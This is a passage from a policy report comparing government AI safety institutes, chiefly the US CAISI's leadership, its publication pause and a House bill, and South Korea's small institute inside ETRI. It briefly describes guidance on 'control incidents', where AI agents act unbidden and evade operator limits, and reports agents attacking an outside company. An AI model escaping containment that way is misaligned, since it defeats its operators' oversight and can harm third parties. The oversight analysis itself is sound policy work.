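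Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science, held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and spent three years as a vice president at MITRE (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). He was advising the deputy commerce secretary when the job opened, so he knew the department well. He was a safe choice after a failed appointment, but he had less direct experience of frontier models than Burns had.

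At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to manage CAISI with him: Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported this, citing The Information, which cited a senior Commerce official. If the account is correct, the White House's influence over the centre began in the spring, with Lutnick's consent, and the events of the autumn extended it.

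### June 2026: classified testing goes elsewhere

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It set up a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely. Trump had rejected an earlier draft that allowed 90 days because he thought it would hold back innovation.

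Trump put three agencies in charge of the "classified benchmarking process" that measures what these models can do in cyber attacks:

- the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks;
- the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, which helps to defend power grids, hospitals and other essential services;
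- the Treasury, which knows the risks to banks but has little experience of testing AI.

The three also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. The Commerce Department, which houses the government's main AI testers, is only consulted.

There are good reasons to keep some cyber tests secret. A test may rely on a software flaw that the public does not know about, or on intelligence about how a foreign government attacks networks. CAISI's mandate covers unclassified evaluations, so in principle it could develop methods in the open and the NSA could apply them to secret material.

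*White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* (Gil, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June that some officials thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. The new testers also had staffing and leadership problems. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, pointed out that CISA had lost a third of its staff and had been without a Senate-confirmed head since Trump took office. The administration had also removed leaders of the NSA the year before. The order did not specify where either agency would find people to test frontier models.

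Ten days after signing the order, the administration acted against a developer without waiting for any tests. The Commerce Department used its power to control exports of sensitive technology to tell Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company took the models down. Amazon had raised concerns about the models' safety before the decision, which came from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, not from NIST.

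This was awkward for CAISI. One of the best arguments for placing the testers in NIST was that NIST could not punish anyone, but the secretary who oversees NIST also oversees a bureau that can stop a company from serving its foreign customers. Companies will remember that, and a developer that trusts the testers may still wonder who else in the department will read their findings. No public evidence suggests that CAISI's work led to the action against Anthropic.

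### The order to stop publishing

The Wall Street Journal also reported on 9 June that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the executive order. CAISI could still evaluate models internally and work with other agencies. The week before, OpenAI had asked for CAISI to be strengthened.

The instruction followed growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyber attacks or develop biological weapons. A detailed report can also help attackers, so a short pause while officials work out what is safe to publish would be reasonable.

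Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, thought the centre should keep publishing where it could. In a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Kratsios (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he praised the NSA's cybersecurity expertise and asked the administration to let it work with the centre. He argued that open findings help outside researchers and companies test models better. His main example was DeepSeek, where CAISI's public warnings about security flaws had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

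Budd's example may have had some influence. On 17 July, five weeks after the reported pause, the centre released an evaluation of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, which the company Z.ai had published in June. CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and in cyber tasks it was about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

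The assessment is a good example of what NIST's approach can add. CAISI put Chinese and American models on one scale, on which a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has about a 91 per cent chance. The chart shows the statistical uncertainty around each estimate, and an appendix explains the method. A minister or a company's security chief can see from the chart how far apart the models are, which a list of separate test scores would not show.

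NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported mixed results on safety. GLM-5.2 refused fewer sensitive questions about biology than the American models used for comparison, and it helped to develop cyber exploits. It appeared to resist some attacks on its safeguards better than other Chinese open-weight models did. But this resistance offers limited protection, because anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get round its safeguards.

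The pause therefore did not end all publication. It may have applied mainly to American models, or officials may have made an exception for a report that served American policy. In either case, the government would be telling the public about the weaknesses of Chinese models in detail while withholding what it knows about the more capable American ones.

CAISI has also continued to publish guidance. In October it issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies to prepare for and respond to "control incidents" during training or testing. In these incidents, an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and gets past the limits its operator has set. The guidance advises companies to prepare a way to shut the agents down, keep the evidence, check the containment before work resumes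 and notify the government.

The June 2025 mandate did not name loss of control as a risk. Since then, AI agents have attacked an outside company, and three government agencies have written guidance on handling such incidents. The guidance also shows that CAISI and the NSA can work together, as Budd had hoped.

On 24 November NIST published a further draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and invited comments on how to measure uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using a model. An uplift test usually compares people who have the model with similar people who do not, for example on a laboratory task. The comment period runs until 22 February 2027. Three months is normal for NIST and gives outsiders a fair chance to find mistakes, but the leading companies may well have released new models before the final version appears.

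### Rivalry in Washington and a second resignation

In June, several offices were competing for influence over AI policy. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. Lutnick had gained influence through the action against Anthropic. Fall and Cairncross were both holding technical meetings in Washington. Companies with a new model to discuss may not have known which of these officials they needed to satisfy.

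CAISI was in a weak position in this contest. Its director had no direct access to the president, its parent agency had no tradition of fighting over policy, and the new executive order had placed the most sensitive tests elsewhere. Its strength was technical knowledge, which mattered less because the dispute was mainly about authority. The White House was also short of technical knowledge. Sriram Krishnan, a senior adviser on AI, was about to leave, and so was the head of policy in Cairncross's office.

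Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months, and gave no public reason. A Commerce official said that everyone had understood the appointment to be interim from the start. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head and was already considering candidates for the permanent post. Commerce officials expected to name someone within weeks but had not done so by 8 November.

Raman, the acting head, also runs the whole of NIST, whose laboratories work on subjects from fire safety to quantum physics, so he has little time for one small centre. He can protect CAISI inside the agency better than an outsider could, and his presence keeps it close to NIST's other experts. But researchers considering a job there and developers seeking a lasting agreement cannot know who will set the programme in six months. After the departures of Burns and Fall, a good candidate for director would also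 want to know how much support the White House would give.

### The autumn renaming and the move towards the White House

The second renaming was part of a wider change in terminology. In late September Trump ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its list of tasks stayed almost the same as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The administration also uses the term for ordinary AI systems, so the new name does not limit the centre to machines that surpass people.

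In early October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy across the government (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The same month he made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar. On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and a desire to have the centre's leaders closer to where decisions were made.

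By then at least six offices had a part in testing AI or in deciding what happened to the results:

| Office | Where it sits | Its part |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Commerce Department, inside NIST | Unclassified evaluations, guidance and voluntary agreements with developers |
| NSA | Defense Department | Classified cyber tests; its director decides when to share the assessments |
| CISA | Department of Homeland Security | Joint responsibility for the classified tests |
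| Treasury | Its own department | Joint responsibility for the classified tests |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | White House | Part in the pause on CAISI's reports; due to supervise some of its senior officials |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | White House | Due to share that supervision |

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which it did not name. The story, which ABC News ran, relied on two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The request fits the plan reported in October, though it may have gone to more than the three officials in that plan.

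Some critics fear that the White House will make testing political. The centre's findings concern cyber attacks and biological weapons, and officials who want good relations with AI companies might soften or withhold an unwelcome result. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, told the AP she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts.

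Others expect the centre to gain from the change. Officials who work near the president can bring a worrying result to people with the power to act on it, and they may find it easier to ask for money. Britain's experience partly supports this view. UK AISI's staff had a direct route to the prime minister while Leung advised him, and Burnham read from the institute's letter in public soon after he received it.

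The British arrangement was public, though, since Leung held a published post as the prime minister's adviser. An informal reporting line leaves it unclear who gave an instruction and who should answer for it. If a report on a dangerous model fails to appear, Congress will have to find out whether Raman, Lutnick or someone in the White House stopped it.

The new reporting line weakens the separation that NIST's technical staff normally keep from political decisions. That separation rests largely on custom, so officials can abandon it without an announcement. The change removes no legal protection, because CAISI was never legally independent. The commerce secretary, a presidential appointee, could already give it orders.

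The evidence so far fits the critics' fears better than the supporters' hopes. The office of one of the two White House supervisors had already helped to stop the public reports and had asked companies to delay British testing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that in early November the same office declined to release key documents about the voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them. The benefits of closeness have been harder to find, and in November the centre still had its old budget and no permanent director. A permanent head with a clear public role, or a large increase in funding, would be good evidence for the supporters' view.

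### The House bill

Congress began asking in August why the centre's public reports had stopped. The House Science Committee had already voted unanimously on 25 June for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law. The bipartisan bill would also rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee voted before the autumn renaming, so the name in the bill no longer matches the one the administration uses.

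The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice the current level. An authorisation permits spending, but Congress must provide the money each year in a separate appropriations act, and it can provide less than the authorised amount. The centre could therefore be established in law while its budget stays at $10 million a year.

Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" for all the work it would give the centre. He offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported an increase but did not want the argument to endanger the bill. He promised to work on the figure with the sponsors before the bill went further.

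This was a sensible way to keep every member's support, but $20 million and $100 million would fund different kinds of institute. With the smaller sum, CAISI could write guidance and test a few important models each year. The larger sum would bring its budget close to the British institute's and let it build difficult new tests as fast as the old ones become too easy for the models.

The bill also caps the number of "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. Obernolte also offered an amendment to remove this cap, but withdrew it too, acknowledging that the right number was not yet clear. The cap could matter as much as the budget. If Congress raised the funding to $100 million but kept a low cap, the centre could buy more computing power and pay more contractors, but might still lack the experts to design a test or judge its results.

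The number of people who now work at the centre is uncertain. The AP called the division "tiny" in November and mentioned departures, but gave no headcount. Araujo and colleagues estimated around a dozen staff in October 2024, before the change of government and the growth to six technical teams. If each employee costs $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and overheads, the $10 million budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The true number is therefore probably well below 40, unless other parts of NIST lend staff.

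A statute would keep a future commerce secretary from closing the centre, but Congress would have to specify in the text who may see its reports and who its director answers to. The Brennan Center has pointed to a more ambitious option, an independent authority that would test advanced models and perhaps license them. Obernolte is also working with Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, on a broader draft that would put the centre into law and override many state laws on AI. Overriding state laws is much more contentious than putting the centre into law, and could slow down a measure that passed its committee with no votes against.

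The committee's vote in June is the last reported step for Obernolte's own bill. The first year of funding it covers began on 1 October. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

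## South Korea: an institute of about thirty people inside a state research laboratory

South Korea already has the kind of statute that the American centre does not yet have. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, provides for an AI Safety Institute. The institute opened more than a year before that as a unit of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state laboratory, and it remains one. It has about thirty researchers, but only six were testing models in September 2026. Foreign developers do not have to show the institute a model before releasing it.

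### What ETRI is and who pays for it

ETRI is a public laboratory for information and communications technology, based in Daejeon. It dates from 1976, and its president, Park Se-woong, says it supplied the technology South Korea needed at each important step of its rise in the field, according to 김 (2026), in *[ETRI 컨퍼런스 2026]50주년 ETRI, 새 반세기 비전 제시...AI·국가임무에 방점*. For example, it helped develop the digital mobile phone network that the country launched in 1996. Companies pay ETRI royalties to use its inventions.

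ETRI is a separate legal entity, so its researchers are its employees rather than civil servants. The state pays for most of its work, and the National Research Council of Science and Technology, a public body under the science ministry, supervises it along with about twenty other state-funded institutes. ETRI lists the AI Safety Institute among its research departments, alongside laboratories for telecommunications and the metaverse. Formally, then, ETRI's president and the research council stand between the institute's director and the science minister.

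For decades ETRI's researchers had to win outside projects to pay for their research and their own salaries. The government is ending this system. It now guarantees salaries and wants the laboratories to concentrate on national missions, mainly through "strategic research projects", which have reached a 40 per cent share at ETRI, according to 김 (2026), in *[ETRI, 출연연 전략연구사업 앞장]전략연구사업 비중 40%...임무형 R&D에 역량 집중*. 송 (2026), in *박세웅 ETRI 원장 “AI 기반 국가임무 중심 연구기관으로 대전환”*, reported that Park, who took office in mid-2026, wants ETRI to depend less on commissioned government research.

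The change should be good for a testing institute. Researchers who depend on contracts tend to run the tests that clients will pay for, and an unwelcome result could lose them the next contract. The transition has been untidy, though. At a parliamentary hearing on 20 October, a senior science ministry official admitted that the ministry had probably not consulted researchers enough when it designed the new system (reported by 정 (2026), in *[2026 국감] '더도 말고 덜도 말고 딱 알맞은⋯' 정책 찾아야*).

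A state laboratory is also exposed to changes in public research funding. In 2024, the year the institute opened, the government cut the funding of 23,155 of the 33,156 research projects that were due to continue, by a total of about 3.5 trillion won, according to a ministry survey described by 정 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 윤석열의 'R&D 예산 삭감' 폭거, 재발 방지 대책이 없다?*. The government of President Lee Jae-myung, elected in 2025, has promised to prevent a repeat but has not yet decided how.

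### From the Seoul summit to an office in Pangyo

President Yoon Suk-yeol promised an institute on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI summit in Seoul. The next day his science minister, Lee Jong-ho, named ETRI as the host. "We cannot ignore our anxiety over associated risks to our society," Lee told reporters, according to Daum News' *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024). He did not explain why he preferred ETRI to a new agency.

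The government probably placed the institute inside ETRI mainly because this was faster than setting up a separate body. Britain, the United States and Japan already had institutes, and South Korea had just hosted the meeting at which governments agreed to link their institutes. A new state research institute would probably have needed legislation, and Yoon's party had lost the parliamentary election in April. ETRI already had AI researchers, a personnel office and a budget, and the ministry could give it a new task without the National Assembly's approval.

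ETRI could also hire outside the civil service, and a recent case suggests that this helps. In 2026 a new unit of the science ministry tried to recruit 26 AI experts as civil servants to build public AI services. Eleven passed the selection, but four of them withdrew, leaving seven who were expected to start, as 서 (2026), in *[단독] "개발자도 안 뽑히고 사업도 중복"…야당, AI혁신추진단 내년 예산 전액 삭감 추진* reported in November. For 23 of the 26 posts, the normal salary ceiling was below 100 million won a year (around $70,000). Korean AI developers with more than 12 years' experience earned 107 million won on average in early 2025, and large companies sometimes pay twice that. A safety institute inside the ministry would have had to recruit from the same people on the same terms.

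Officials spent the summer of 2024 visiting the British, American and Japanese institutes and consulting advisory committees. On 18 October they presented their plan to a strategy committee that includes the prime minister. The plan, as described in the Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*, gave the institute three research divisions, for policy, evaluation and technology, and the goal of becoming "a global AI safety hub representing the Asia-Pacific region".

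The institute opened on 27 November 2024, six months after the announcement. Its offices are in Pangyo, a technology district just south of Seoul where many Korean software companies have their headquarters. The location probably helps with recruitment and with visits to companies, but ETRI's main campus is much further south, so the evaluators do not work alongside most of ETRI's other engineers.

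### Ten people, then about thirty

Under the October plan, the institute would open with ten ETRI employees and some staff seconded from other organisations, and about twenty more people would join from 2025. On opening day only eight people had moved over from ETRI, and the institute expected to have 18 staff by January and about 30 eventually, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. The newspaper saw the staff shortage as a limitation of the link with ETRI and compared it with the British institute, which had roughly 130 people.

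The institute appears to have reached its target within about a year. In January 2026 about thirty of its researchers attended a workshop in Pangyo on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Korea AISI's *[워크숍 업데이트] 인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026) (Korea AISI is the institute's own short name). If all of them were employees rather than people on loan, the institute had made the twenty or so hires the plan called for.

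Most of these people do not test models. In September 2026 Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026) put the number who carry out technical evaluations at six, about one in five of the institute's researchers, against 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States. Such counts depend on who qualifies as an evaluator, and the British figure may well include people with broader research jobs.

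Korea AISI's *Organization* shows three sections and a support office. The first section covers policy, international cooperation and national security, and the third does basic research. Only the second runs evaluations, and it also identifies risks, develops safety frameworks and builds the equipment for evaluations. An institute that has to send people to international meetings, advise ministries and answer companies needs staff for that work as well as for testing models.

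Kim Myung-joo, the director, expected "sharply increased funding" in 2026 and wanted to spend it on more testing and on partnerships with groups such as Scale AI, according to *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025). The government does not appear to publish a separate budget for the institute. For 2027 the ministry has proposed 27.4 billion won (a little under $20 million) for all its work on AI safety and trust, which includes deepfakes and ethics as well as evaluations. This is 36 per cent more than in 2026, so the 2026 figure must have been about 20 billion won.

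The institute's share is probably much smaller. Edaily reported that its budget and computing power were well below those of Britain, the United States and Japan, and the American centre has only $10 million a year.

The ministry is spending far more on developing AI than on checking it. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) compares the 2027 safety figure with the 6.15 trillion won for AI models, computing and data, which is 224 times as much. In 2024 the ratio was 36 to 1. Safety spending has grown since then, but spending on graphics processors and data centres has grown much faster. The ratio is not very informative on its own, because testing a model costs far less than training one. But if Korean companies use the new processors to train many more models, the same six evaluators will have many more to test.

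### The search for a director

On 27 June 2024 Bang Seung-chan, then president of ETRI, told reporters that he was looking for a leading scholar to direct the institute and that Ha Jung-woo was a candidate, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute*. Ha ran the AI innovation centre at Naver Cloud, part of the company behind South Korea's largest search engine, and had helped to build its language models. State laboratories seldom name candidates publicly before an appointment, and even more rarely name executives from private companies.

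Bang could be so open because the government had relaxed the pay rules the day before. State laboratories had a cap on researchers' salaries, but the new measures let them spend their royalties on staff. This in effect removed the cap for any laboratory with enough income of its own. ETRI gained the most because it had earned 101.2 billion won in royalties over three years. It could now pay the director of the safety institute more than it paid Bang.

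There was a large gap to close between pay at state laboratories and pay in industry. The head of the Institute for Basic Science, one of the best-paid leaders of a state laboratory, earned 300 million won a year, while Naver's chief executive received 600 million won in 2023 before bonuses. ETRI's royalties came to about 34 billion won a year, more than the ministry plans to spend on AI safety in 2027. Inventors and other departments also have claims on that money, but ETRI could still have funded a few high salaries from it. This is an unusual advantage for a host body, and a new agency with no patents would not have had it.

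On 12 November 2024 the science ministry announced that Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University, would be the institute's first director, for a three-year term ending on 11 November 2027 (The Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director*). Ha later joined the government as senior presidential secretary for AI, in June 2025.

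Kim trained as a computer scientist at Seoul National University and has spent much of his career on security and digital ethics. According to Korea AISI's *AISI Leadership*, he introduced the country's first declaration on AI ethics, the "Seoul PACT" (publicness, accountability, controllability and transparency). He has led a research centre on AI security and ethics since 2019. He has also represented South Korea in an international expert group and helped draft the AI Basic Act.

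Kim's appointment suggests that the ministry had come to see the institute mainly as a place for policy, cooperation and public trust. A former developer like Ha would have known from experience how companies train a large model and where they take shortcuts. Kim knew the ministries, the coming law and the foreign institutes. He also hadn't recently worked for any of the companies whose models he would test, whereas Ha would have had to judge the models of Naver, his former employer. Collin Burns later lost the top job at the American centre over worries about a similar conflict of interest.

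The choice has brought continuity. Since Kim took office, Yoon has lost the presidency, his successor has appointed a new science minister, and ETRI has changed its president. Kim was still running the institute in November 2026, and had by then led it for longer than anyone has led its American counterpart. A fixed term at a state laboratory gives less protection than a statute would, but it has worked well here. Kim's background may have been more of a drawback on the technical side, because an experienced model builder might have attracted other engineers from industry, the people the institute is shortest of.

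### A mandate to help companies

At the opening, Kim promised "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency". He said this partly to reassure Korean companies, which were waiting for the AI Basic Act and feared a second set of rules from a new safety body. The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024) quotes him as saying the institute would support local companies and reduce risks that might hold them back abroad.

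The mandate covers misuse, technical faults such as false answers and bias, and AI that escapes human control. The institute is supposed to evaluate models, study policy, work with foreign institutes and help Korean companies make their products safe. Korea AISI's *AI Safety Policy* adds a consulting service, assessments of new technology and work on national security to the policy role. The January workshop was part of the national security work. Eleven Americans attended from the State Department, two national laboratories and CAISI, and the discussion concentrated on biology, where Korean evaluators can learn a great deal from laboratories that study weapons.

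Helping Korean companies abroad has been one of Kim's priorities from the start. A week before the institute opened, he talked to European officials about how Korean companies could avoid some regulatory checks when entering the EU market. Two years later he still wanted other countries to recognise Korean test results, so that companies would not have to repeat similar tests in each one. This would save companies money and give them a reason to volunteer for testing. But foreign regulators will accept the results only if they believe the Korean tests are strict, and they may be harder to convince if the institute advertises its help to exporters.

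The institute also founded a consortium on its first day. Twenty-four organisations signed a memorandum, including Naver, the telecommunications company KT, the messaging and internet company Kakao and several leading universities. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub... 'AI Safety Research Institute' Opens*, the members planned to develop safety frameworks together, prepare responses to international rules and cooperate on technology. The consortium gave the institute, which began with eight people, a way to reach specialists it could not employ.

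One visible result of the consortium so far is a modest addition to the Korean edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which the institute published in March 2026. Korea AISI's *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개* (2026) explains that the institute added examples of Korean law and technology from consortium members. The consortium may also create a conflict of interest, because Kakao is a member and the institute has helped to assess AI at Kakao. Publishing the method and scores would let outsiders check that a partner gets no special treatment.

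The policy staff also produce regular forecasts. For the fourth, described in Korea AISI's *네 번째 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발표* (2026), they analysed news from February to April 2026 to find which terms were most closely connected with the others. "Governance" came first on all three measures they used, the first time one term had done so. Experts then wrote scenarios around the results. The method suits a small team because the material is public and needs little computing, but it measures what journalists write about, so it would miss a danger that the press has not noticed.

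### What the AI Basic Act changed

The National Assembly passed the act in December 2024, a month after the institute opened. In the official English text from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), Article 12 covers the institute and Article 11 covers a separate AI Policy Center. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the act as *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), and its introduction to the translation says the law "establishes an AI safety research institute".

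Article 12, as passed, says that the science minister "may" operate an institute. It lists tasks such as analysing risks, studying policy and evaluation methods, working on technology and standards, and cooperating with other countries, which is roughly what the institute already did. The article gives the institute a legal basis that its British and American counterparts lack, and officials can cite it when they ask for money. But it does not require the minister to run the institute well, and it may not require the minister to run one at all. This protection is weaker than the statutory footing that campaigners want in Britain.

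The act left the institute inside ETRI and did not make it a regulator. The institute still recruits through ETRI's hiring site, according to Korea AISI's *AISI Career*. The ministry also placed the Policy Center, which opened in June 2026, inside an existing body, the National Information Society Agency (NIA), according to 강 (2026), *인공지능정책센터 출범…AI 정책·기술 지원 맡는다*.

The NIA also handles much of the work on "high-impact" AI, the act's term for systems that can seriously affect people's rights or safety, for example in hiring, lending or medicine. Eight employees do this work, and all of them also have other jobs, according to 최 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직⋯NIA "증원 검토"*. The NIA's president has said he will consider adding staff. The safety institute may be better off without this work, since guiding hospitals and banks through the act could easily have taken up all its time.

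The act's rules for the most powerful models have had little effect so far. Some of its duties apply only to models whose training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. No model had to comply with these duties in June 2026, according to *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU* (박, 2026). The authorities also depend on developers to tell them how much computing the training took, because outsiders cannot measure it by using the finished product.

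### What the institute has tested

In its first two years the institute assessed the safety of models from the government's programme to develop Korean foundation models, general-purpose models that others can build on. It also took part in assessments for Kakao and the National Assembly before they deployed AI systems, and studied the safety of AI agents with a research body in Singapore. This list comes from an interview with the director on the news site ZDNet Korea, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (김, 2026). Kim gave no scores, so readers cannot tell how strict the tests were or whether any system failed.

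He did explain that a Korean institute can add tests in Korean, because the same model may behave less safely in Korean than in English. A good result from a British or American test therefore does not show that the model is safe for Korean users. For instance, a developer may have used mostly English examples to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. The institute began working on this problem with Japan and Singapore soon after it opened. It is a sensible speciality for a small institute, because the largest ones have less reason to test in Korean and fewer people who could do it.

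The institute used to test models by asking a fixed set of questions and judging the answers, but this reveals little about how an agent will act. Kim wants evaluators to place the agent in a simulated environment, give it tools and watch it work through a whole task. In a cyber test, the agent would have to find a weakness, break into a system and reach a target inside it. An older test might have set each step as a separate puzzle.

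Such tests take longer, and evaluators have to repeat them because an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so they need more computing power. Six evaluators could hardly build a test like Britain's Zero Energy network and keep up with their other work.

In October 2026 the institute's staff demonstrated an evaluation platform to visiting journalists. 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니* described tests of recent Korean and foreign models for cybersecurity and national security risks, and for what agents do on their own. The institute can test a foreign model like any other customer once the model is on the market, but has much more difficulty testing it before then.

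### Access before release

In November 2026 Kim said he still had to solve the problem of access to models. "Companies don't invite us in to evaluate just because we want to," he said, in translation. He wants to improve the institute's skills and to win access through diplomacy and new rules. He also stressed that the institute supplies evidence to companies and the government, which decide what to do with it, and that it neither approves nor stops a release.

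Five months earlier, on 17 June, the institute had signed a seemingly promising memorandum with OpenAI at ETRI's Seoul office. OpenAI already had similar agreements with the institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan. According to 박's report on the signing, the two agreed to share methods and benchmarks for high-risk subjects and to exchange technical information for tests in Korean. This helps evaluators design better tests, but a benchmark is of limited use before a model's release if the developer doesn't give evaluators access to the model.

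The institute can get access to models more easily at home. The government supports the companies in its foundation model programme and can presumably require a safety test in return. Kakao and the National Assembly had their own reasons to want a system checked before they used it. South Korea has less to offer foreign developers. OpenAI and Anthropic face no penalty under Korean law if they refuse, and even Britain, which has far more evaluators, lost early access for some weeks when the White House objected.

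Security may be another obstacle, because a company will want to know how well a state laboratory protects its computers before lending it its most valuable unreleased model. At the October hearing, a member of the National Assembly said that 91.3 per cent of the servers at state-funded research institutes had no antivirus software. A ministry official replied that the software was difficult to install on much of the equipment. The figure covers all these institutes and is not specific to the one in Pangyo.

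The institute has asked the government for a test facility, cut off from outside networks, with the hardware and tools to run AI models. Korean companies would share it. An agent that misbehaved during a test could not do damage elsewhere, and developers would have less reason to worry about theft. This seems the most useful of Kim's current plans because it addresses both the shortage of computing and concerns about trust, though it would not persuade a foreign company that has simply decided to wait.

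### Proposals to enlarge it

The small number of evaluators became a political issue in the autumn of 2026. On 6 October Lee Ju-hee, a member of the governing Democratic Party, criticised the science ministry over the gap between spending on AI and on AI safety. The ministry said it would announce safety measures in December, according to Edaily's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026). Two weeks later another member, Lee Jeong-heon, contrasted the institute's six evaluators with Britain's 200 and called for more staff, but did not ask the government to take the institute out of ETRI.

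Some lawmakers also want to strengthen the law. Between late June and early August, they introduced nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act, which had been in force for half a year. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes one from Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party that would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Somebody would have to test a model before the state could designate it, and the institute is the obvious candidate. If the bill passed without money for more evaluators, the institute's six evaluators would have much more work.

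Kim does not think the institute can carry out every safety test itself, because someone who knows about dangerous chemicals may know little about teenagers' dependence on chatbots. He wants specialist companies to test in their own fields while the institute helps them reach an international standard. That would add evaluators without adding posts at ETRI. The institute would still need enough experts to notice when a private tester had done a poor job, especially if the developer was paying for the test.

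Kim is also taking on new work with the public. An AI safety portal where people can report harm and find the right authority could open in early 2027. On 12 November the ministry and the institute started a group of 80 volunteers who look for errors and dangers in AI services. The institute checks their reports and passes them on to the companies. Kim argues that agents can now harm people who never used them, for instance by deleting someone else's files, and that those people need somewhere to turn. He has a point, but checking complaints takes time, and the people who test models may have to do some of it.

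If it separated from ETRI, the institute could set its own priorities, and its director could take a worrying result to the minister without going through a laboratory president who oversees many other departments. But it would lose ETRI's royalties and have to build its own administration, which would leave several of its about thirty people doing payroll and procurement. More evaluators and the shielded facility would help sooner, and the ministry can pay for both while the institute stays at ETRI.

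## Japan and Australia: small institutes that work through other agencies

Japan placed its institute in an agency that promotes information technology, and Australia made its institute a branch of the industry department. Both institutes are small and have no power over companies, but each has its own director and programme, whereas France and India have no separate institute. The Japanese and Australian institutes get much of their technical work from people employed elsewhere in the public sector, while South Korea's institute belongs to a laboratory with its own engineers.

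### Twelve ministries and a secretariat

The Japanese government founded the Japan AI Safety Institute in February 2024, two months after the G7 countries agreed on a policy framework for advanced AI through the Hiroshima AI Process. The institute's host is the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body that works on computer security, data quality and digital skills. By July 2026 the IPA had become the Innovation Platform Agency, with the same abbreviation.

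In a launch statement carried by the EU-Japan Centre (2024), the economy ministry said it made this choice to use the knowledge and the networks, in Japan and abroad, that it had built up through the IPA and AIST, a national research institute. As in South Korea, using an existing body was also the quickest way to start.

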